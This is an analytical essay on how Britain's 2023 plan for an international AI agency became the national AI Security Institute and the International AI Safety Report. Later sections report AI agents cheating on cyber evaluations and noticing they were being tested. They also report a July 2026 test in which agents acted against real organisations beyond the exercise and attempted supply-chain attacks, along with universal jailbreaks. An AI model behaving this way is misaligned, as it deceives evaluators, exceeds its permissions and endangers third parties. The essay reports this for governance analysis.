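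Shanghai thus gained the kind of headquarters that Sunak's phrase "geographical home" had suggested for Britain. The organisation also has a treaty, a governing council and a secretariat. Its priorities are to build up AI skills and technology in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with users, and support the UN's work. SESEC's summary mentions no inspections and says that the organisation respects national sovereignty. The signing came about a year after Li's proposal, and joining was probably easier because members did not have to let anyone into their data centres.

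SESEC noted that most of the members have limited technical capabilities, and said it was unclear whether they would adopt Chinese-led standards. Britain's plan, by contrast, would have had capable members, but only a few.

### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was the most prominent supporter outside the AI industry of an IAEA-like agency for AI, but he wanted it to belong to the UN. Britain used its presidency of the Security Council in July 2023 to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the meeting as one of the signature events of the British presidency. Foreign secretary James Cleverly chaired it, and Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were due to brief the Council.

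In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) thanked Britain for convening the debate. He then called for a "new United Nations entity", as VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported. The Chinese ambassador said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. The meeting was a briefing, which lets the Council hear speakers and state positions but does not itself create anything.

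Britain could in theory have offered to host a UN agency, as it has hosted the International Maritime Organization in London for decades. But the British government wanted to move faster than the UN usually does. Clifford told MPs that Britain was fully engaged with Guterres's new advisory body on AI, but had been wary of relying on it for the next summit because "these things traditionally take a long time". Britain had therefore turned away from the UN, the one forum that China had said should coordinate.

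The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was less keen on an agency than Guterres had been. The proposals in its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, included the scientific panel that the UN later created, an exchange for AI standards, a network to develop skills, a global fund and an AI office inside the UN Secretariat. The press release for the report described them as "light institutional mechanisms to complement existing efforts". The report discussed an international AI agency only after its main proposals, among its reflections on institutional models, under a heading phrased as a question.

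Governments now also have the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussing AI policy. American and Chinese representatives took rival positions when it met in early July 2026. According to TNW, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and China offered its cheap open-source models to the world. The following week, China opened its own organisation in Shanghai, with Guterres at the ceremony. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) noted that the new organisation is independent of the UN system, so China was not relying only on the UN either.

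### Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, on which any inspectorate would have depended, have since begun to deal with each other directly. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel, or what each would have to tell the other.

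*Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. The White House had said the two countries agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the report calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

Such a channel does much less than the IAEA. It lets one government warn or question the other after something has gone wrong, but neither can use it to check what the other says. Neither account mentions inspectors or a role for a third country. The agreement shows that the two governments will discuss the dangers of AI when it suits them, so their rivalry cannot fully explain the lack of an agency in 2023. They may have preferred to talk directly.

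### Britain's missing law

Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation when it had no AI law of its own. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, raised this on 26 June, in the same Lords exchange in which Lord Harries asked about the IAEA. Hansard records him asking "how on earth" the government would reconcile its "tentative and voluntary sectoral approach" with Sunak's warnings of an existential threat and his desire to lead the world in AI safety, and whether a "screeching U-turn" was on the way. Viscount Camrose rejected the word "tentative" and said that the white paper avoided duplicating the work of existing regulators and left room to adapt. Lord Kirkhope, from Camrose's own party, then warned against overregulation.

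Sanchez-Graells applied the same criticism to Britain's standing abroad. Sunak was expected to offer a model less "draconian" than the EU's and more stringent than anything in the United States, but Sanchez-Graells doubted that a set of principles could be called stringent. Japan had had similar principles since 2019. The Information Commissioner's Office, one of the British regulators that would have to apply the new principles, had already pointed out shortcomings in the white paper. Sanchez-Graells also thought other countries might suspect Britain's motives, because the government's Taskforce was partly meant to give Britain its own AI models, and a country trying to catch up has an interest in helping to write the rules.

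His claim that experts were united in putting the risk of extinction "close to zero" was weaker, because Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had just signed the extinction statement. But his argument about Britain's credibility does not depend on that claim.

By November, members of Sunak's own party were making similar complaints. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the government did not include one in the King's Speech, which lists the laws ministers plan for the coming session. The Conservative MP Tracey Crouch said that Britain seemed to be lagging behind other jurisdictions. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, replied that the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed.

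Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chairman, compared this with the United States, where Harris had said the new institute would give regulators technical guidance on matters like labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms. Mian said it was too early to know whether the British institute would do the same. Clark also brought up a voluntary British standard under which public bodies record how they use algorithms. More than a year after its launch, they had published only six records. Mian denied that Britain was behind and said it was moving very quickly on safety.

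The critics showed that Britain had no AI law for other countries to adopt, and ministers did not dispute it, but it is less certain that a host country needs one. Austria has hosted the IAEA since 1957 without ever running a commercial nuclear power station. Its neutrality in the Cold War helped make Vienna acceptable to both sides, and Britain, as a close American ally, could not offer the same neutrality. A law giving the government power to inspect Google DeepMind, which was based in London, could have let Britain show other countries how inspection worked in practice. Instead, the companies had promised access voluntarily.

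### Money and time

Bloomberg called Britain a "junior partner", citing Sunak's trip to Washington for Biden's backing before he hosted the summit. It also cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index that put investment in British AI companies at $4.4 billion in 2022, less than a third of the Chinese total and less than a tenth of the American one. Two of Britain's best-known technology companies, DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, had looked to the United States for investment.

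Clifford described London's position more favourably, saying that the few companies able to train models on the largest scale were all in the United States, London or China. But the London company belongs to Google, so an agency that wanted to restrict the company's models might have had to deal with the American government as well as the British one.

Sunak also had little time left in office. Camrose said the government planned no AI legislation in the coming session, which Bloomberg noted could be the government's last, according to polls. Sunak lost the election in July 2024. No foreign official is known to have objected on these grounds, but any government asked to spend years negotiating a treaty would have wondered whether the next prime minister would still want it. A new government might have kept the idea, since the Labour MP Darren Jones had suggested hosting an agency before Sunak's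 interest was reported, and Blair and Hague had campaigned together for Sentinel.

### Britain as a broker

Supporters of Britain's effort thought Britain could bring other governments together even if it could not lead them. In September 2023, Olivia O'Sullivan of Chatham House urged Britain to take on a "problem-solving role" in the global effort. Cuéllar called the summit "a major diplomatic breakthrough" because it had brought ministers, companies and scientists together and won support for an international panel of experts. Many of the ministers responsible for digital policy were meeting for the first time, and he thought the trust they built was arguably as important as the commitments. Cuéllar had ties to the summit, since Carnegie staff had helped with parts of it and had argued for the panel and for testing before release.

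In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, an article for the Institute for Government in London, Matthew Gill thought the summit's results were near the upper end of what anybody could have expected two weeks earlier. But other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hope of global leadership, and might not do so again. He saw only a small chance of Britain leading a regime that included both the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and China, with its greater economic power. He thought a flexible alternative to the EU's rules might appeal to some countries, but would carry less weight now that Britain was outside the bloc. He advised Britain to aim for an influential seat at the table.

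Having no AI law may even have helped Britain at Bletchley, since it was not asking the Americans, the Chinese or the Europeans to adopt its rules. But a broker's influence depends on the parties wanting its help, and hosting a meeting does not give a country a permanent role. South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next two summits. Mian told the committee that Britain had set "a lot of the tram lines" by hosting the first. When an MP asked whether the next two would also focus on safety, Clifford said that the hosts would decide, though both had accepted on that basis.

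## How the international role became a national testing institute

In June 2023 nobody in the British government could properly test a frontier AI model. The closest it had to a testing body was the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million and was only starting to recruit. Ministers had set up the taskforce partly to give Britain its own AI models, but by November its job was to test models built by other developers. Examining models was the only part of an inspectorate's work that companies had already agreed to.

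Sunak had announced at London Tech Week in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised that access. An international agency would have needed a treaty to get the same access. The Taskforce got its promise within days of the first newspaper stories, though it covered only one government and nobody had yet written down the terms.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce and began hiring from universities and AI companies. Emran Mian, a senior official, later told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials had worried about attracting good people but were "pleasantly surprised". Hogarth's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

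### "With an international offer"

On 22 September, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that he wanted the Taskforce to become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer" (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*). He did not propose a global AI agency, although António Guterres wanted the UN to run one.

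Sunak did not explain the offer. It could have meant sharing test results, testing models on behalf of other countries or letting them join. But the permanent structure would be British, with other countries as its customers or partners. In June he had spoken of Britain as the "geographical home" of global regulation, which could have described an institution that belonged to several governments.

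Dowden's reasons also favoured national bodies. He said companies must not "mark their own homework", and that only nation states could reassure people about the gravest national security threats. He added that it was important to build this capacity in "liberal, democratic countries". Intelligence agencies know most about how an attacker might build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and they are unlikely to share that knowledge with an organisation that any country can join.

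The idea of a more international body had not entirely disappeared by early October, when The Guardian saw a draft agenda for the Bletchley summit that mentioned a possible "AI Safety Institute" as part of international cooperation. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, responded on X that "most countries will want to develop their own capabilities in this space", particularly for evaluating frontier models, according to Greenberg's *Collaboration is Key to UK Gov's AI Safety Summit*.

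This is the clearest explanation any British official gave at the time for keeping the work national. Clifford had been talking to other governments for several weeks, so he may have been repeating what they told him. If the Americans had mentioned their own planned institute months before Bletchley, as a British official later said, Clifford probably knew about it when he wrote the post. He could also have been lowering expectations for the summit, which was only weeks away. He did not say that anyone had turned down an institute in London.

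Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in a speech on 26 October, arguing against rushing to regulate. He said governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, so Britain would first build its own ability to test AI models. In their June report, Blair and Hague had made much the same case for starting with a laboratory.

This was a good argument against detailed safety rules, because nobody in 2023 knew which test results should stop a model's release, but it was a much weaker argument for leaving access voluntary. Parliament could have required companies to submit their most capable models for testing without deciding what would count as a pass. Nuclear inspectors ask states for design information before they know whether anything is wrong with a plant, and a law on access to models could have worked similarly.

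The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called it a "global hub" and said its mission was to prevent surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and exchange information with others. Hogarth and the advisory board stayed on. Mian told MPs that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade.

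The hub's international side consisted of partnerships with the American institute and the government of Singapore, and friendly statements from Canada, Japan and Germany. Other countries had no seats on a governing board, did not vote on which models to test and did not help fund the hub.

### What the nine companies agreed

Sunak's meeting with like-minded countries that day produced an agreement on testing. Clifford told the committee that it covered the G7, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain added the French company Mistral, which published its models for anyone to use, and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford hoped that any company building models so advanced that their abilities were unknown would eventually join.

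Clifford used GPT-4 to explain why the institute was needed. OpenAI finished the model in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, mostly in-house with a few contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but did not expect it to happen again. In 2022 OpenAI had no serious rival selling a similar chatbot, but by late 2023 it would lose customers with every extra month of testing. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats.

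As Clifford described it, the companies would work with governments, including their security services, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* covers societal harms as well as national security, and testing after release as well as before. But it gives governments only a role "in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", which a government could fulfil by checking that a company had hired an outside tester.

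The governments also hoped to share results with other countries "where relevant" and to work towards common standards "in due course". The press release does not say what a company would have to do if a test found something dangerous.

The agreement had no legal force. Clifford told the Labour MP Dawn Butler that the companies had entered into it in good faith, but that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the British government's press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

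### How a test worked

AISI needed an access agreement with the developer before it could test an unreleased model. Clifford described these agreements as "very complex documents" because they had to protect trade secrets, intellectual property and security. Officials were still negotiating them with the three leading companies in November, five months after Sunak announced the access.

The agreements gave AISI what Clifford called logging-free access, meaning the developer would not use the testers' questions in any future version of the model. The Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe had asked whether a model might learn from the tests. Without this protection, a government's questions about weapons could end up in the next model's training data.

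AISI's principle was to test a model in the form the public would get, so it did not ask for the model weights. If the company planned to offer a chatbot, officials would use the chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), officials needed to test it that way too. But if the company planned to publish the weights, officials needed the whole model.

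Testing the finished product was a reasonable way to judge what a customer could do with it. It was less useful for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what the company could do with the model internally before release. OpenAI's founders had worried about the building of superintelligence, and a test of the finished product comes rather late to address that concern.

The testers then tried to draw out dangerous abilities. They presented early results at Bletchley, including some on misuse and on whether AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could escape their operators' control. Another demonstration showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Mian admitted that much of this work had not been peer reviewed.

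AISI gave its findings to the government and to the developer, which could fix any problems, and published some of them. Mian wanted as much of the work as possible to be public, but said that tests of the most sensitive abilities would have to stay secret.

| | IAEA inspection | AISI test of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | The state has agreed by treaty to admit inspectors, within set limits | The developer agrees, and can withdraw |
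| Scope | All nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, under a comprehensive agreement | The models that a developer supplies |
| Method | Inspectors measure material and may not operate the plant | Testers run the model themselves |
| Publication | Trade secrets stay confidential; a finding of non-compliance goes to all members and the UN | Testers publish selected results |
| Consequences | The Board can report the state to the Security Council | The developer decides whether to change or delay the model |

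Like AISI, the IAEA cannot force its way in, so the difference in their rights of entry matters less than the consequences of a refusal. A state that keeps inspectors out risks a finding of non-compliance, whereas a developer that withholds a model from AISI has at most broken a promise, and the public may never hear about it.

### The institute by late 2026

The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in 2025. The examples of current research on its website include cyber misuse, the control of AI systems and their influence on people's views, but not bias, which had featured at its launch. In mid-2026 the institute put its budget at £66 million a year, up from about £50 million at the start and roughly a tenth of the IAEA's. It had more than 100 technical staff and priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. Its directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate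 Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Developers have continued to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, both times with the American institute. A year later it examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 it published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and by October it was testing the newest generation of models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

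AISI also tests Chinese models. In 2023 Clifford had thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime, but when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, AISI can run the model without permission. IAEA inspectors have no equivalent, because states don't make their plutonium publicly available. But AISI can only test these models once they are public, when it is too late to stop anyone from copying them. In July 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

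After three years of testing, the institute can also measure how fast AI is changing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

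These measurements depend heavily on the test setup. AISI found in 2026 that giving agents more computing power during an evaluation changed how capable they appeared and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing. It also found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Nuclear inspectors do not face these problems when they weigh plutonium, because its mass does not depend on the resources used to measure it and the material cannot act to change the result.

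### A test that got out

The AI Security Institute's best-documented recent evaluation went wrong. In late July 2026, AISI had AI agents make 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. It wanted to know what the models could do for an attacker, so it made the conditions permissive. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in such tests have access to the open internet, and some safety filters are switched off.

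On 28 July staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. They found that in 10 of the 122 attempts, an agent had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The split alone is a poor guide to which model was riskier, because risk also depends on how many attempts each model made.

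The activity had gone on since 25 July. In its technical paper, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the institute said that the agents' attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. Scientific American reported in *AI agents went rogue again* that the institute had seen signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

Unlike nuclear inspectors, AISI's testers have to operate what they inspect, often in a less restricted form than the public will use, so testing carries some of the risk it is meant to detect. An international inspectorate would have had the same problem, and its position would have been more awkward if its agents had attacked organisations in a member state.

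The institute disclosed the incident within about a week and has kept working on it. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October the institute described changes to its own security and published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. A company with a product to sell might have been slower to publish all this, though OpenAI and Anthropic also reported their own incidents that summer.

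### Voluntary access and the search for a law

The first doubts about AISI's access to models came within months of Bletchley. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. MPs also wanted the institute to name the models it had tested, give the results and say whether it had asked for changes, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

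AISI had already said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Both accounts could be true if some companies had given it access and others had not. Outsiders and most MPs could not tell which companies had, which is one reason the committee wanted a list.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 accepted that AI needed its own legislation. In its reply to the committee, it promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Statutory status would not by itself let the institute demand anything from developers, so even this promise might not have changed its access to models.

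More than two years after the election, the institute still had no such power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised its work as "invaluable" but noted that it was not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see new models before release, hear about incidents or prevail in safety disagreements with companies. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers over access, weak controls on what companies do with models before release, and no power to halt a deployment.

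Ministers had by then started to seek stronger powers. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the defences of essential services such as energy and health. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, said the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

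Smith opposed the amendment, and her account may overstate its reach in practice. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. The bill had not become law by the end of November. But if Smith is right about the wording, the government was asking Parliament for powers closer to an inspectorate's than anything a minister had publicly proposed in 2023.

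Such a law would have limited reach because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Britain could threaten to keep a company's products out of essential services, but it could not send officials into a data centre in Texas. Companies might also respond by releasing products later in Britain. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had already delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

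### The network of institutes

Clifford was right that other countries would want their own capabilities. AISI agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly with the American institute and to exchange findings, staff and access to models. It has also made arrangements with Canada, France, Germany and Australia, among others.

Many of these bodies also belong to a network, which first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network, which did not include China, had nearly the same members as the testing agreement at Bletchley, with Kenya added and the EU in place of Germany and Italy.

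The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the American and British institutes, it no longer has "safety" in its name. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, including one in 2025 on how to evaluate AI agents. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue writing down good practice.

Without common testing methods, governments cannot rely on each other's work. Two institutes might test the same model and get different results because one gave it more computing power. The IAEA similarly needed agreed definitions and measurements before its conclusions meant the same thing in every country. Unlike the IAEA, however, the network has no inspectors, and a member that learns of a dangerous model in another country has to rely on that country's government to deal with it.

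On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up AISI's expertise to other countries, which sounds like the "international offer" that Dowden had mentioned three years earlier. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of the compact's four principles would be that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. The recent Budget had also provided £500 million for cyber defence, protecting public services and testing frontier AI, though the announcement did not say how much would go to the institute.

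The G20 includes China, which was not part of the Bletchley testing agreement. Burnham's announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, or whether a company or government could refuse them.

### Useful or dependent

Supporters of the institute can point out that it was testing models within months of the first reports of a London agency, long before governments could have agreed a treaty. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress on increasingly powerful agents, but thought it was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

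Some evidence suggests that AISI's work makes products safer. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past a model's safety rules on almost any subject. Computer Weekly reported that finding one had gone from taking minutes to taking several hours over successive generations of models, although the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers had their own reasons to improve, so AISI is not responsible for all of this progress, but it tells them about the flaws it finds, and they would probably have fixed fewer without it.

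Clifford also denied that the companies had captured the government. He said the summit's approach was that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the companies facing it were very large. His reply addresses the worry that big developers wanted rules to burden small competitors, but not the worry that they could choose how much scrutiny to accept.

Critics have focused on this dependence. In July 2026 a research group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. A tester that relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests has a reason to avoid offending them. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, but such evidence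 would be hard to find because its agreements and many of its results are confidential.

The supporters have the stronger argument on speed and practical value. A treaty agency announced in 2023 might well still have been negotiating its powers in 2026, and its inspectors would have needed the kind of research AISI has been doing before they could judge a model. The institute has come to resemble Sentinel, the laboratory that Blair and Hague wanted, but without the member countries or the prospect of compulsory testing.

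Comparing the institute with a treaty agency is too lenient on ministers, however. They could have set up the same institute in November 2023 and asked Parliament to give it the right to test models before they were sold in Britain. American companies might have resisted, and some products might have arrived late. But the institute would not have depended on companies' promises for its first three years, when the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months.

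The institute has expressed more worry in its advice over that time. In the letter that Burnham asked it to publish on 30 November, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

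## How the advisory role became an international scientific report

In October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that Britain was planning an international advisory group on AI, loosely modelled on the IPCC. Experts would serve in rotation and write a report every year. In June the newspaper had described plans for a regulator and a research laboratory. Other governments could accept an advisory group much more easily than a regulator.

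By 2 November the plan had shrunk again, to a single "State of the Science" report. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing research on the abilities and risks of frontier AI and identify where more research was needed. They would not make recommendations on policy or regulation. Countries at the summit would send representatives to an advisory panel, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The only firm deadline was for one report before the next summit.

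Matt Clifford explained the idea to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days later. He said the IPCC had inspired the report, but his team was "slightly careful about the analogy" because it did not fit fully. He called the report a "track 2" process, a diplomatic term for contacts between experts rather than officials. Governments would nominate the panel's members, but he expected most to be academics from outside government, which would let all 28 countries take part on equal terms.

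Many governments nominated officials anyway. The UK government's list of the panel as of July 2025, *International AI Safety Report*, has 31 people. It describes only four as professors or academics, although a few others run research institutes. At least a dozen work in ministries or other government offices. France chose its national coordinator for AI, and the United States chose a lawyer from the Commerce Department. Some governments probably wanted a representative who would report back to them. The choice of officials mattered less than it might have, because the panel can advise Bengio but cannot overrule him.

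### Who has the last word

The British government published the procedure in February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Strictly, its rules cover only the first report, in an interim and a full version. The process that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe for the second edition is broadly similar, with more outside reviewers. Put together, the steps are:

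1. Bengio decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft their chapters from published research. They may use work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly, but they should acknowledge its limitations.
3. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
4. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. The 2024 rules require the panel to meet at least twice.
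5. Bengio and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, Bengio decides.
6. The panel sees a nearly final version, and members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Scientists write the IPCC's reports too, but governments have final approval of the part that most people read, the summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member countries go through it line by line and must reach consensus, with the authors present to make sure that it still matches the science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the member countries also set the rules for preparing reports and handling conflicts of interest.

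The IPCC is also far slower. Its sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 authors and thousands of expert reviewers, according to the German foreign-policy institute SWP (2025). An AI assessment on the same timetable would have begun before modern large language models existed and come out in the year GPT-4 was released. Bengio's team published an interim report six months after the Bletchley summit. Planning for the second full edition began in February 2025, and it came out a year later.

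Government approval accounts for only part of the difference in speed. An IPCC approval session usually takes a week or two of an eight-year cycle. Most of the cycle is spent writing three large reports and then a synthesis, with several rounds of review. Bengio's report is quicker mainly because it is one document on a narrower subject. Government approval of its summary might have added only a few weeks, provided that no government refused to compromise.

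When governments approve a report's wording, they find it harder to dispute the findings afterwards. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* recounts that the IPCC was founded in 1988 and reported "a discernible human influence on global climate" in 1995. Governments, including those of oil-exporting countries, had agreed to that wording, so their diplomats could not easily treat it as the opinion of a few scientists. The AI report lacks this protection. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any of the governments that supported it, so a minister can welcome the whole report while rejecting any inconvenient finding.

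### From the interim report to the second edition

Officials soon renamed the "State of the Science" report the "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", and it later became the International AI Safety Report. Britain and South Korea released the interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Gilbert + Tobin, it was 130 pages long and drew on experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

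The full version was due by the end of 2024 and appeared in January 2025, a little over a year after Bletchley. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, counted 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Bengio soon decided that a yearly report was too slow. In October 2025 his team published a first "Key Update" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and he wrote in its foreword that important changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks. The update covered new abilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November. Bengio wrote there that developers had found better ways to train and monitor models, but that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm.

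More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 100 experts contributed. The report found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. A study cited by the UN's scientific panel in July found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure would have risen to about an hour at some point between June and September.

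The second edition handles disagreement by setting out the possibilities without choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress through 2030 would slow or level off because data or energy ran short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically as AI began to help with AI research. They used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make these possibilities more concrete.

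This is an honest account of what was known, but a government can use it to support almost any policy. A minister can justify waiting by expecting progress to level off, or emergency legislation by expecting it to accelerate. Line-by-line approval would not have helped much, because governments negotiating the text would probably have kept all three possibilities or made them vaguer.

The report is more useful where it distinguishes a lack of evidence of danger from evidence of safety. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This does not mean the tests showed that the models would help, but the companies treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution. Policymakers can learn something from that even though nobody has measured the danger exactly.

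Bengio and colleagues reported that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests. Tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities. An international inspectorate founded in 2023 would have had the same problem by 2026, whatever its legal powers.

### How the United States dropped out

The American government took part at first, and the Commerce Department's nominee was still on the panel list in July 2025. The second edition lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, and the United States is the only country from the July list that is missing. Bengio said the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

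The Trump administration may have objected to something in the report, or it may just have been avoiding international commitments in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The report lost the backing of the American government, which matters more to frontier AI than any other, but still came out on time for the AI summit in India. Under the IPCC's rules, an American refusal to accept the summary could have delayed publication. Britain's rules did not require government approval, and although its absence weakens the report's authority, it also allowed publication to go ahead. Researchers at eight American universities helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the 18 companies that reviewed it.

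The companies' role in the review calls for some caution, because they were commenting on an assessment of their own products. However, they could not change the text themselves, and civil society groups also reviewed it.

### Who runs it, and who reads it

Britain still runs most of the operation. According to the announcement of the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the British government commissioned the report and AISI houses its secretariat. The report lists nine secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute with which Bengio is affiliated. The British Crown owns the copyright.

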